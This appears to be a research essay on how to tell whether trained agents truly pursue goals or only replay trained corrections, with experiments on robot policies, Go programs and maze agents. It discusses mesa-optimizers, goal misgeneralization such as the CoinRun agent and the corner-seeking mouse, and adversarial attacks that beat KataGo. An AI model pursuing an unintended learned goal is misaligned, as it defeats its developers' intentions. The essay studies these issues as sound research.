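Here π_β models how an agent pursuing U would behave. It is called a "maximum entropy" policy because it is the most random policy that achieves a given average utility. At β = 0 it chooses actions at random, and as β grows it approaches optimal behaviour. For a single decision, the probability of each action is proportional to e raised to the power of β times the action's expected utility. The calculation uses the β that best predicts the observed actions, and log(1/n) is the baseline for random guessing.

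The mouse in the earlier example goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1, the best-fitting β is ln 2, because the model then goes towards the cheese with probability 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8.

Suppose the utility function on the grid subtracts one point for every step before the agent reaches the goal. An undisturbed run has 20 steps, each with four possible moves, only one of which is best. The highest possible score for 20 such choices is 20 × ln 4, or about 27.7. The goal-seeker, the place-seeker and the copier all get this score, just as the mouse with two fixed reflexes got full marks. Adding the familiar pushes changes the score, but the three policies still tie because they act identically in every state they visit. For the same reason, no other score calculated from these actions could separate them.

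Experiments by MacDermott and colleagues show a related ambiguity between goals. They used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff, and enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The optimal policy's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since success at an easier task is weaker evidence of pursuing it. But when the algorithm searched for a utility function itself, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it behaved like an agent whose goal was only those squares.

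MEG compares goal pursuit with random behaviour, so one possible improvement is to compare it with a stronger alternative. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) had already tried this in *Agents and Devices*. They start with even odds that an object moving on a grid is an "agent", described by its goal, or a "device", described by its reactions, then update those odds based on its path. When the object went straight to a magenta balloon, the odds favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, the odds favoured a device.

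Their devices, however, react only to the object's last move and the type of cell in front of it. None is a copier that knows its position and has a stored action for each region. If they included such a copier, trained on walks to the magenta balloon, it would predict the straight path as well as the goal does. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that their probability depends on the observer's background knowledge. An observer who knows that the agent trained on such walks should give the copier a substantial prior probability, which would greatly reduce the 940 to 1 odds.

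A more promising change is to calculate the score in new states. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only under the conditions in which it was measured. They suggest that measuring it after interventions might distinguish true goals from ones that merely fit the original behaviour, but leave this to future work. For runs that start at (23, 0), the goal-seeker and the place-seeker would each score 3 × ln 4, or about 4.2. The standard formula can mislead for the copier, which reliably walks in the wrong direction, because consistently avoiding an outcome scores as highly as consistently reaching it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version that makes the score negative when the agent does worse than random, and a test that includes the copier would need that version.

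## How far do trained corrections reach, and can they turn into goal pursuit?

A test outside the trained range separates the two explanations only if trained corrections tend to fail there. The worked example in the previous section assumed that an agent with only trained corrections would pass such a test one time in ten. Several experiments suggest that learning is often at least that narrow, though only one, on the board game Go, used agents trained on corrections. But some researchers argue that sufficiently varied training makes goal pursuit the simplest policy that works.

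### A policy that looks up its movements

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* that diffusion policies work by memorizing the movements in their training data. They trained one to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place. The places were evenly spaced over the work area, except for an empty square in the middle. They then put the cup between the training positions, slid it across the empty square or out of the fixed camera's view, added unfamiliar objects such as a hammer, and replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

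To measure copying, they compared each sequence of movements from the policy with the training sequences:

similarity = 1 − (distance to the closest training sequence) / (distance between the two closest training sequences)

Suppose the two closest demonstrations are 10 cm apart on average. A path halfway between them scores 0.5, and a path half a centimetre from one of them scores 0.95. When the cup was halfway between two training positions, the policy's path closely matched one of the neighbouring demonstrations. It would have scored about 0.5 if it had learned how the movement should vary with the cup's position. Even in response to the cat and the dog, the policy produced a movement from the training data, usually one of the same two sequences or the same single one. This counts against the suggestion in the original *Diffusion Policy* paper that such policies may synthesize novel behaviour.

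A policy like this can still recover. When it finishes a stored sequence, it observes the scene again and may select a different sequence that suits the hand's new position, much as the copier on the grid did. He and colleagues also built an explicit version of such a policy, a table that finds the stored image most similar to the current one and plays back the movements that followed it. With the cup in its training positions, the table and the diffusion policy both succeeded in every trial on the real robot. The table took about 0.009 seconds per decision and the diffusion policy 2.65 seconds, so the table is also a comparison agent that needs little compute.

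The demonstrations were ordinary grasps, and the paper describes no injected noise or deliberate recoveries. The experiment therefore shows how little a large network may generalize from clean data, but it does not directly test how far a trained correction extends. The dataset was also small, and He and colleagues expect that much larger ones may lead to real generalization.

### Reaching for the usual place

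Larger robot policies can be just as tied to familiar scenes. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, three networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Current models of this kind succeed in over 90% of runs on the standard LIBERO tasks, but those test scenes hardly differ from the training scenes. LIBERO-PRO changes the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the background.

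OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once the object was more than about 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, and π0.5 stopped at about 0.4. The robot's hand tended to go to where the object had been during training. On one set of tasks with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of runs and the other two in none.

In one task, the instruction was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the experimenters removed the bottle, the robot closed its gripper on the empty spot, and when they put a can of alphabet soup there, it picked up the soup. It also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "xxx". The "xxx" result is weaker evidence against goal pursuit because that instruction has no correct response, but closing the gripper on an empty spot is much harder to reconcile with the goal of holding the bottle.

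Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policies rely on rote memorization. But, as with the copier and the place-seeker on the grid, a failure after the object moves doesn't show whether the hand is repeating a stored movement or heading for a remembered place. Zhou and colleagues also changed the scenes before each run, not during it, and they don't say whether the policies' training data contained corrections.

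Results can differ a lot between kinds of change. A policy that tolerates a new colour may still fail when the object moves, so a single average hides what the policy has learned. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, therefore reports 200 runs for each combination of task set and change.

### Defences against a known exploit

Go programs offer a direct test of trained corrections. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, normally plays far better than any human, but earlier researchers trained an adversary that beat it in 97% of games. The adversary led KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the ring, a threat KataGo did not detect in time. Otherwise, the adversary played poorly enough to lose to amateurs.

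From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions where this exploit was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. These games are recovery data for a board game, because the program starts in trouble and has to learn a way out. The program trained this way never lost to the original adversary.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the defended programs. They also built their own defence through nine rounds of training. In each round, the program learned to beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then learned to beat the improved program. The win rates depend on how far ahead the defended program searches, measured in visits per move. KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits.

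| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attack wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Variant of the ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Elongated ring | 4,096 | 4% |

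The gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, was a new idea. The other attacks all used rings and differed only in the ring's shape, its position or the stones inside it. To a human player these differences are subtle and don't make the defence any harder. The programs trained for nine rounds beat almost every adversary they had already faced, but what they learned didn't carry over reliably to the next variant.

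These figures describe worst cases. Each adversary was trained to find the weaknesses of one program, whereas a gust of wind isn't aimed at a robot's weak side. A correction could handle nearly all random disturbances and still fail against one found by looking for its weaknesses. Extra search can also make up for a poor learned defence. For example, the elongated ring's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the program had eight times as many visits.

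KataGo is also an example of an agent that may well have a goal but lacks a skill it needs. It searches through continuations and favours those that its network rates as likely wins, so there is a stronger case that it represents a goal than there is for most of the robots discussed so far. It loses to the ring because it misjudges whether its stones are safe.

### The argument from compression

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known reason to expect goal pursuit from varied training. The argument is that training tends to favour policies with short descriptions, and in a varied environment a list of correct responses gets very long. A policy that stores an objective and searches for actions that achieve it can stay short, because it works out each response as needed. Training on varied tasks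 should therefore favour such policies, which the paper calls mesa-optimizers. The stored objective would be a represented goal.

In a grid with 20 rows and 20 columns, a table of correct moves needs 399 entries if the goal never moves, one for each cell except the goal. If the goal can be in any cell, the table needs 400 × 399, or 159,600, entries. Randomly placed walls would make the table far larger, because the correct move would also depend on the layout. A program that searches for the shortest path to the goal has the same length in all these cases.

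A simple rule can also replace search, without a table. On the open grid, the rule "move to the goal's row, then along it" is very short and works for every position of the goal. It uses the goal's location but requires no search or prediction. The rule fails when walls block the path.

Training with more pushes may not make goal pursuit more likely. The cart's steering rule, for example, needs only one number no matter how many pushes training includes. The argument is much stronger when variety in training changes which route leads to the goal than when it only knocks the agent off a fixed route.

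Networks also don't always find the shortest policy. The diffusion policies that He and colleagues discuss typically have over 100 million parameters and train on 50 to 200 demonstrations, so they have plenty of room to memorize. He and colleagues also trained a smaller network, with about 9.5 million parameters, to produce points on the outline of a star. With 20 training points it reproduced those points, and with 100,000 it learned the whole outline. This fits the idea that more data favours general solutions. Learning an outline isn't the same as acquiring a goal, though, and the compression argument remains a prediction about which policies training will favour.

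### What robustness implies about world models

Two theorems replace the appeal to simplicity with a proof, but they prove only that the agent has a world model, meaning information that predicts how the environment works. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent whose environment changes, and describe that environment as a causal network, which records which variables directly influence which others and with what probabilities. A local intervention changes one variable without regard to the others, for instance by setting it to a fixed value or shifting it by a constant. Adding random noise to a variable is a mixture of such interventions.

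Their main result is that if an agent chooses optimally under every mixture of local interventions, its choices determine the causal network for all the variables that affect its success. An invented medical example illustrates the idea of the proof. A program guesses whether a patient will develop a fever, and earns a point if it is right. The experimenters tell it that the patient has taken a certain drug, and that there is a probability p that another treatment has made fever impossible. If the drug alone leads to fever with probability q, the overall probability of fever is q(1 − p), and an optimal program guesses "fever" as long as this is above one half. If the program changes its guess when the experimenters raise p to 0.375, q must be 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. They can repeat the test with patients who haven't taken the drug. If q differs for these patients, the program's guesses have revealed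 that the drug affects fever.

If an agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered network is approximate and may leave out weak causal links. When the agent's regret (how far it falls short of the best possible result) is small, the errors grow in proportion to it.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent must know what has changed and cope with every local intervention on every relevant variable, whereas engineers usually randomize a limited set of variables within limited ranges. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer changes to have learned less of the network. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as predictions. A robot arm changes its own position whenever it moves, so the theorem as proved doesn't apply to it, though Richens and Everitt expect it can be extended.

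Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do cover agents that act on their surroundings. The agent receives a goal as an input, such as "reach this state, then that one", and chooses actions to achieve it. The number of subgoals in the sequence is its depth. Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then an observer can work out the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

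√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most about 0.11 for n = 51 and 0.06 for n = 201. So even an agent that often fails needs an accurate model to handle long sequences.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals that it can't achieve together. For example, a robot might succeed either by turning left and then having a door open on at least seven of its next ten pushes, or by turning right and having the door open on at most six. If it turns left, it must in effect be treating the door as one that usually opens at least seven times in ten. Repeating the choice with other thresholds narrows down the probability that a push opens the door.

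The theorem assumes a finite, fully observed environment whose rules don't change and where every state can be reached from every other. In simulations with 20 states and 5 actions, the method still recovered an accurate model on average when the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. But Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for goals it must achieve with its very next action without learning anything about the environment's transition probabilities, so success at immediate corrections is no reason to expect a world model.

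### A map with no destination

Richens and Everitt stress that a causal world model can serve any objective defined over the same environment. Like a town map with no destination marked, it can be used to reach different places, so two agents with identical models could head for opposite corners of a room. A represented goal would determine which corner each agent heads for.

Neither theorem proves that agents acquire such a variable. Richens and Everitt take the agent's utility function as known, and Richens and colleagues supply the goal from outside. Both infer a world model from the agent's success at goals, whereas an observer who watches a robot recover wants to infer that it has a goal.

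The theorems also don't specify what form the model takes. Richens and colleagues' procedure uses only the agent's choices, so it would work on a huge table that stored the right move for every state and goal. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model for planning. Knowledge and goals can also be separate in practice. For example, the Rubik's Cube hand had information about the cube's size in its memory but received each target from other software.

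The theorems make it less plausible that a few local reactions could explain everything a capable agent does. If an agent succeeds at many long tasks in varied conditions, its policy must contain a lot of information about the consequences of its actions. Recovery from one kind of push falls far short of that range of success.

### Which goal does varied training produce?

Even if varied training leads an agent to pursue a goal, that goal may be the wrong one. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains competent in new situations but behaves as if it were pursuing an unintended goal. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level is an example.

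Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how much of training has to distinguish the intended goal from a proxy to prevent goal misgeneralization. In one of their environments, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the corner. A level is distinguishing if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly and still do badly by the intended reward. Levels with the cheese in the corner are never distinguishing, however much their walls vary.

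Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most α in average reward. If α is 0.01 and training only gets within 0.02 of the best possible average, training could produce the corner-seeking mouse. The theorem shows that this can happen but gives no estimate of how often it will.

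The experimenters tested this with domain randomization in three environments, training agents with different shares of distinguishing levels.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy | Share needed for the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

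With smaller shares, the agents scored poorly on the intended reward in distinguishing levels but well on the proxy. They had learned to navigate but not what to look for, and the varied walls and starting positions had not helped them learn it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training for minimax expected regret instead, which means looking for the policy with the smallest average regret when an adversary chooses the worst mix of levels for it. The corner-seeking mouse has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps giving it those levels until it changes. A policy within 0.02 of the optimum for this objective is also within 0.02 of the best average reward under any other mix of the available levels. The guarantee requires that distinguishing levels are available and that the reward in them is correct.

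In practice, the training software estimates the agent's regret in many levels and keeps returning to those where it is highest. In Cheese in the Corner, every version of this method produced the intended behaviour even when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest version also made random edits to levels and computed the exact regret, which is feasible in such small mazes. It worked in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. When the same method estimated regret from experience, it did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests, because the agents rarely found the best result and the estimates were misleading.

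For recovery, the kind of disturbance therefore matters more than the amount. If the cup never moves during training, pushing the robot in ten thousand different ways does not favor learning to seek the cup over learning to go to its usual place.

The order of training matters too. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that learned to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a new maze each time. Twelve agents trained on one object, and 96 more trained on one object and then a second, with 3 million steps per stage. The experimenters then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, running 100 trials for each of 276 pairs. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had seen before.

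They tested whether the choices were consistent by giving every object a score for each agent, as in chess ratings. The model is

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If three objects have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose each object over the next about 73% of the time, and the first over the third about 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training had not required these choices to be consistent with each other.

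Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and they valued the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. An agent trained on a red cross and then a black cross would therefore tend to develop a stronger preference for crosses than for black objects. Reversing the order of two objects with a shared feature could change the final preferences considerably.

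A strong attraction to crosses and a weaker one to red would also produce a consistent ranking, so the ranking doesn't prove that the agent represents a goal. But early preferences persisted, so judging an agent by its most recent training can mislead. If robots behave similarly, a final round of recovery data may add corrections without replacing what they had already learned to seek.

### Why training noise doesn't count against a goal

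If a robot practised with pushes in training, its recovery from a similar push is little evidence for either goal pursuit or mere trained correction. In the earlier calculation, one success in a discriminating test took an observer from even odds to 8 to 1 in favour of a goal. If she then learns that training included thousands of similar pushes, recovery becomes about equally likely under both explanations, which takes her back to even odds, not to 8 to 1 against a goal.

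She would need a reason to think that practice with pushes makes goal pursuit less likely before going below even odds. Narrow learning isn't such a reason, because the diffusion policy learned narrowly even from clean demonstrations, and KataGo has narrow defences but also searches for winning moves. The compression argument, if it is right, suggests that some kinds of varied training make goal pursuit more likely. Training noise is a confound because it gives the recovery another possible cause, but a robot that has practised with pushes may still be trying to reach the cup.

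## Which new perturbations separate trained corrections from goal pursuit?

To separate the two explanations, a perturbation has to put the agent in a discriminating state. An experimenter can find and use such states in four steps:

1. Describe the trained range from the training data.
2. Write down what each explanation predicts in states outside that range, and keep the states where the predictions differ.
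3. Apply the perturbation while the agent is doing the task.
4. Score the agent's first actions and its route, as well as whether it reaches the goal.

She should write the predictions down before running the test, because almost any successful route looks purposeful afterwards.

### Which states are new?

A description of the trained range should cover the states and goal positions in the data, the size, direction and timing of the disturbances, and where the corrections led. For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, it should also cover the states the agent happened to reach during training, which the finished policy may never visit.

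Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide the states of an environment into three groups:

- **On-policy states** are the ones that the trained agent meets when it acts normally from its usual start.
- **Off-policy states** are ones that some other policy could reach from that start, but this agent doesn't.
- **Unreachable states** are valid states of the environment that no policy could reach from that start.

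One example of an unreachable state comes from a small grid where the agent must move right at every step but can also move up or down at the same time. It can never get into the upper left corner, but an agent placed there could still reach the goal. Off-policy states are a weaker test because an agent that stores one move per cell could handle all of them perfectly if it had visited them all in training. An outsider without the training records can't tell whether it did. If engineers pushed the agent or varied its start during training, the resulting states should count as reachable too.

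Witty and colleagues tested Deep Q-Networks on Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player earns a reward the first time it crosses each line segment and has to avoid five enemies. They produced off-policy states by making the agent take 10 or 20 random actions, or by giving it control partway through a game played by a person or another agent. They produced unreachable states by building an editable copy of the game. In one example, filling in a single segment before the start brought the level slightly closer to completion, but the agent's reward fell by about a factor of ten. After changes to the segments or the starting position, the agent often stood still and crossed no segments.

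Success in an unreachable state doesn't prove goal pursuit either. When Witty and colleagues began each training episode with 50 random actions, the resulting agent earned almost twice as much in the unreachable states as the standard one. One explanation, from *Explore-Go* (2024), is that an agent that trains on more of the reachable states is less likely to depend on coincidences, such as a background colour that happened to accompany the right action. Better corrections can therefore carry over to states that the agent could never have met in training.

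### How far is far enough?

The simplest way to measure novelty is the distance to the nearest training state. A state usually combines quantities with different units and ranges, so the experimenter has to scale them. One standard formula is the Mahalanobis distance d, given by

d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

where s is the new state, μ is the average training state and Σ is the covariance of the training states. Suppose the position of a robot's hand typically varied by 2 cm sideways and 0.5 cm in height during training, independently of each other. A sideways displacement of 2 cm then has a distance of 1, while a vertical displacement of 2 cm has a distance of 4.

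Comparing pixels works badly for camera images, because a change in lighting alters every pixel while a moved cup alters only a few. Witty and colleagues instead compared activations in the network's last layer, which reflect what it has extracted from the image. The agent did worst in the states whose activations were furthest from those in training. But this measure depends on the network being tested. As they point out, a network could also fail because it treats two importantly different states as the same, and the distance would then be small.

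Distance alone can't identify a discriminating state, however well the experimenter measures it. Consider again the robot whose demonstrations go 20 cm forward and then 20 cm right to a cup. Suppose that training also included sideways pushes of up to 4 cm, with corrections that led back to the path. Three policies would fit these data:

- The copier repeats the movement recorded at the nearest hand position in the data.
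- The path-follower heads for the closest point on the demonstrated path and then follows the path.
- The goal-seeker makes the demonstrated corrections within 4 cm of the path, as training required, and otherwise takes the shortest clear route to the cup.

Pushing the hand 20 cm to the left at the bend puts it 16 cm outside the trained range, but all three policies respond by moving right. An 8 cm push to the right, halfway along the forward stretch, puts the hand only 4 cm outside the range, but the policies respond differently. The copier and the path-follower move left, while the goal-seeker moves diagonally forward and right, about 140 degrees away from their direction.

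The experimenter should therefore choose states by how much the two explanations' predictions differ, and use distance from the trained range only to check that a state is new. A state just outside that range is often better than a very distant one, where a network extrapolates so far that neither explanation reliably predicts its actions.

### Scoring the response

After the 8 cm push, all three policies eventually reach the cup, so final success doesn't distinguish them. An average over the whole run can also hide the difference. Arghal and colleagues score agents in grid worlds by per-action accuracy, the share of actions that an optimal policy might also have taken. If the robot moves along a grid in 1 cm steps, the path-follower takes 8 steps to the left, 10 forward and 20 to the right. Only the first 8 steps, to the left, are wrong. Its accuracy is therefore zero over those steps but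 30/38, or 79%, over the whole run, which looks like fairly competent goal pursuit.

The first movement can be turned into evidence with the likelihood ratio from the earlier discussion of Bayes' rule. Suppose the experimenter expects the robot's direction to differ from the predicted one by about 30 degrees either way, following a normal distribution. If the movement is 60 degrees from the goal-seeker's prediction and 80 degrees from the path-follower's, the ratio is

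exp[(80² − 60²) / (2 × 30²)] ≈ 4.7

in favour of goal pursuit. A movement 10 degrees from the goal-seeker's prediction and 130 degrees from the path-follower's gives more than 11,000 to 1, which is far too confident. A robot that slips or misreads an image could go in almost any direction. If she allows a 5% chance of a random direction under both explanations, the ratio falls to about 86 to 1.

She should also wait to score the robot's movements until it has observed the new state after a push. A robot that plans its movements in blocks, as Atlas does, may still be carrying out its old plan just after the push.

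The table shows the first movement each policy would make in several tests, assuming that the copier responds only to the position of the hand.

| Perturbation | Copier | Path-follower | Goal-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gust of air moves the hand 3 cm right on the forward stretch | Left | Left | Left |
| Push moves it 8 cm right | Left | Left | Forward and right |
| Same 8 cm push, with a wall between hand and path | Left, into the wall | Left, into the wall | Forward and right |
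| Hand placed 10 cm past the cup | Right, away from the cup | Left, to the cup | Left, to the cup |
| Same 8 cm push, cup moved to 20 cm right of the start | Left | Left | Backwards and right |
| Cup made worthless | Usual path | Usual path | Stays put or goes elsewhere |

### Disturbances of a new type

A gust of air may be new to a robot that has only been shoved, but it probably has a familiar effect, like the toy giraffe in the Rubik's Cube tests. Trained corrections and goal pursuit therefore both predict recovery. A new type of disturbance can help separate these explanations only if it changes something that the trained corrections depend on and leaves the goal within reach.

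To find such a change, an experimenter can ask which cue the agent might be using as a shortcut. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the Atari game Pong. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can use that paddle to predict where the ball will go. When the researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved, agents played worse. In one version, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, which shouldn't make the ball harder to return.

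These agents had trained with sticky actions, so they had practised coping with noise in their controls, but this didn't help them when they lost the cue. Maps of which parts of the image influenced the agent were also misleading. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent were tracking the ball.

### Blocked paths and direct routes

The 8 cm push tests whether the robot goes straight to the cup or returns to its old path. A direct route is good evidence of goal pursuit only if no correction in training led straight to the cup, and a return to the path is weak evidence either way.

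Blocking the return removes this difficulty. With a wall between the hand and the path, a robot that has only learned corrections should push against the wall or get stuck, while one that pursues the goal should take the open route to the cup. If the robot returns to the path when there is no wall but goes straight to the cup when there is one, trained corrections can't explain the change in route.

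The wall test can mislead in two ways. If training included obstacles, the robot may have learned to slide around whatever is in front of it, and it could reach the cup that way by luck. The experimenter can check for this by blocking the route to the cup on one side and then the other. The wall also changes the camera image, which may be enough to make the policy fail, so she should repeat the push with the same wall placed where it blocks nothing.

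Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) describe a more elaborate blocked route in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. They trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D world where each player receives a goal such as "be near the purple pyramid". In one test, the pyramid stood on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, a situation that never occurred in training. The agent threw objects around until, after about five seconds, a slab landed against the upper floor. It then used a gadget to freeze the slab in place and walked up it to the pyramid.

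Stooke and colleagues suggest that the throwing may have been the agent's general habit when it doesn't know what to do. Freezing the slab and climbing it are better evidence that the pyramid guided its actions. But this is a single case, chosen because it was interesting, and the agent failed at tasks that required several ramps.

### Past the goal

Demonstrations usually end at the goal, so an agent placed beyond it is in a state the data may not cover. The copier keeps moving right, as it did on the grid, while the goal-seeker turns back. The path-follower also turns back, because the closest point on the demonstrated path is its end, at the cup. So turning back is evidence against literal look-up, but not against a feedback rule that returns to the path.

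Training can also include unplanned overshoots. Noise may have carried the demonstrator past the cup, or an agent may have run past it while exploring. Even if training included no overshoots, an agent that turns back may be seeking the cup's usual location instead of the cup. A failure to recover is also ambiguous, because a robot arm beyond the cup may have its gripper facing the wrong way or block its own camera.

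### Moving or replacing the goal

The experimenter has to move the cup to tell whether the robot is heading for the cup or for the place where it usually sits. If she moves it while the robot is recovering from a push, the robot should carry on towards the path if it is relying on trained corrections, but turn towards the cup's new location if it is pursuing the goal and can see the cup. She should also test the move and the push separately, so that she knows which one caused any failure.

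If the experimenter replaces the cup with another object and the robot reaches for it, the robot may be seeking the usual place or may accept anything it can grasp. If it consistently seeks an unintended target from many positions, that is evidence of a goal, though not the intended one, as in goal misgeneralization. Removing the cup altogether makes some scores useless, though the experimenter can still record where the robot goes. Rajcic and Søgaard note that the goal-directedness measure of MacDermott and colleagues is zero for a mouse in a grid with no cheese, because nothing the mouse does can affect whether it gets any.

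Changing an agent's goal mid-task is easier if the goal is one of its inputs. Stooke and colleagues did this with their XLand agent on 500 tasks from a test set. During training, the agent's goal had never changed within an episode. In the test, it pursued one goal for 450 time steps and then received a different one for the remaining 900. The researchers counted only its score after the change. For comparison, they ran the same tasks but erased the agent's memory when the goal changed, so that in effect it started afresh with the new goal.

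The scores were nearly identical. This shows that the agent could redirect its behaviour without having practised a change of goal, and that its memory of the old goal did not interfere. A policy that commits to a goal at the start of an episode, or replays a long plan, would have done worse.

The result is weaker evidence of how the agent uses its goal. The agent had trained on about 700,000 games, whose goals could combine relations such as near, holding or seeing with objects of various shapes and colours. A policy that had learned a separate set of reactions for each kind of goal, and read the goal afresh at every step, would also pass. The breadth of training makes an explicit list of such reactions implausible but doesn't rule out a compact rule like "approach whatever object the goal names". The researchers also gave the agent its goal as an input, so the goal's effect on behaviour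 doesn't show that an agent without such an input would form its own goal.

### Making the goal worthless

An agent could move reliably towards an outcome even if its movements didn't depend on that outcome's value. Psychologists test for this in animals by making a reward worthless, a procedure called outcome devaluation. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed it. They then taught one group to dislike the earned food and a control group to dislike the free food. The earned food was sucrose pellets, which the researchers devalued by pairing them with an injection that made the rats ill (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*).

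Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer produced food. This setup, called an extinction test, prevents the rats from learning during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. Adams and Dickinson found that rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the other group. If pressing were only a reaction to the sight of the lever, the two groups should have pressed equally often. A later check confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so the illness itself doesn't explain the difference.

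An animal acting out of habit can fail this test even when it dislikes the food. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats ate fewer sucrose pellets after the pellets had been paired with illness, but they pressed the levers as much as healthy controls did in the extinction test. When pressing produced pellets again, the treated rats pressed less than the controls.

A failure can also mean that the animal has not yet connected the new value to its actions. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to press a lever and pull a chain, in one order or the other, to get a sucrose solution. Half received the injection immediately afterwards, and half received it six hours later, too late to devalue the sucrose. In the extinction test, the immediate injection reduced the second action but not the first. In another experiment, the first action also fell after the rats had a chance to taste the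 devalued sucrose again. If the rats had not had that chance, a researcher who measured only the first action might have concluded that it didn't depend on the value of the outcome.

With a robot, it is hard to change the value of an outcome without also retraining the route to it. Suppose a robot has learned to fetch a red block from one room and a blue block from another. An experimenter could train it in a third room, penalizing it for touching red blocks, then return it to the original building and record which room it heads for, ending each run before it reaches a block. If the outcome guides its route, the robot should now head for the blue block's room more often, whereas a robot relying on stored reactions should still head for the red block's room as often as before.

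Both blocks should be out of sight when the robot chooses, or it might pass the test by turning away from anything red. A second robot, with the blue block devalued instead, would show whether the extra training had merely made one of the routes less reliable. The test also requires some way for the new value to enter the policy, through further training, memory or an input. Without any of these, a policy can't pass, even if it represents the goal.

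A related test makes an intermediate goal worthless. Arghal and colleagues gave a language model a grid in which it had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to its goal, and it fetched the key every time. When they removed the door, it picked up the key in only 17% of runs, but 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key, so the key still attracted it to some extent. The researchers hadn't trained the model to fetch keys in these grids, so the test shows how easily a goal-like object distracts it, not whether it can abandon a trained habit.

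### Habits that look like planning

A sufficiently elaborate habit can pass even a test designed to detect planning. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) shows this with a popular experiment, the two-step task. In the paper's simplified version, an animal chooses between actions A and B. Action A leads to place *a* 80% of the time and to place *b* otherwise, while B does the reverse. One place gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these reward rates swap every 50 trials.

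Suppose the animal chooses A, ends up in *b* by chance and gets a reward. A planner that knows where the actions usually lead should choose B next, because B is more likely to lead back to *b*. An animal that repeats rewarded actions should choose A again. Researchers have therefore interpreted a switch to B as a sign of planning.

Akam and colleagues simulated an agent that switches without planning. It learns a fixed response to each of four events:

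| Last trial | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Reward in *a* | A |
| No reward in *a* | B |
| Reward in *b* | B |
| No reward in *b* | A |

This agent passes the usual analysis, but it ignores everything before the last trial, so looking at earlier trials distinguishes it from the planner. A second simulated agent is harder to detect. It uses recent rewards to estimate which place is currently better, and has a fixed response to each possibility. It behaved much like the planner and earned rewards about as often. Statistical models could distinguish the two in simulations of 10 sessions with 10,000 trials each, but real experiments usually provide far less data.

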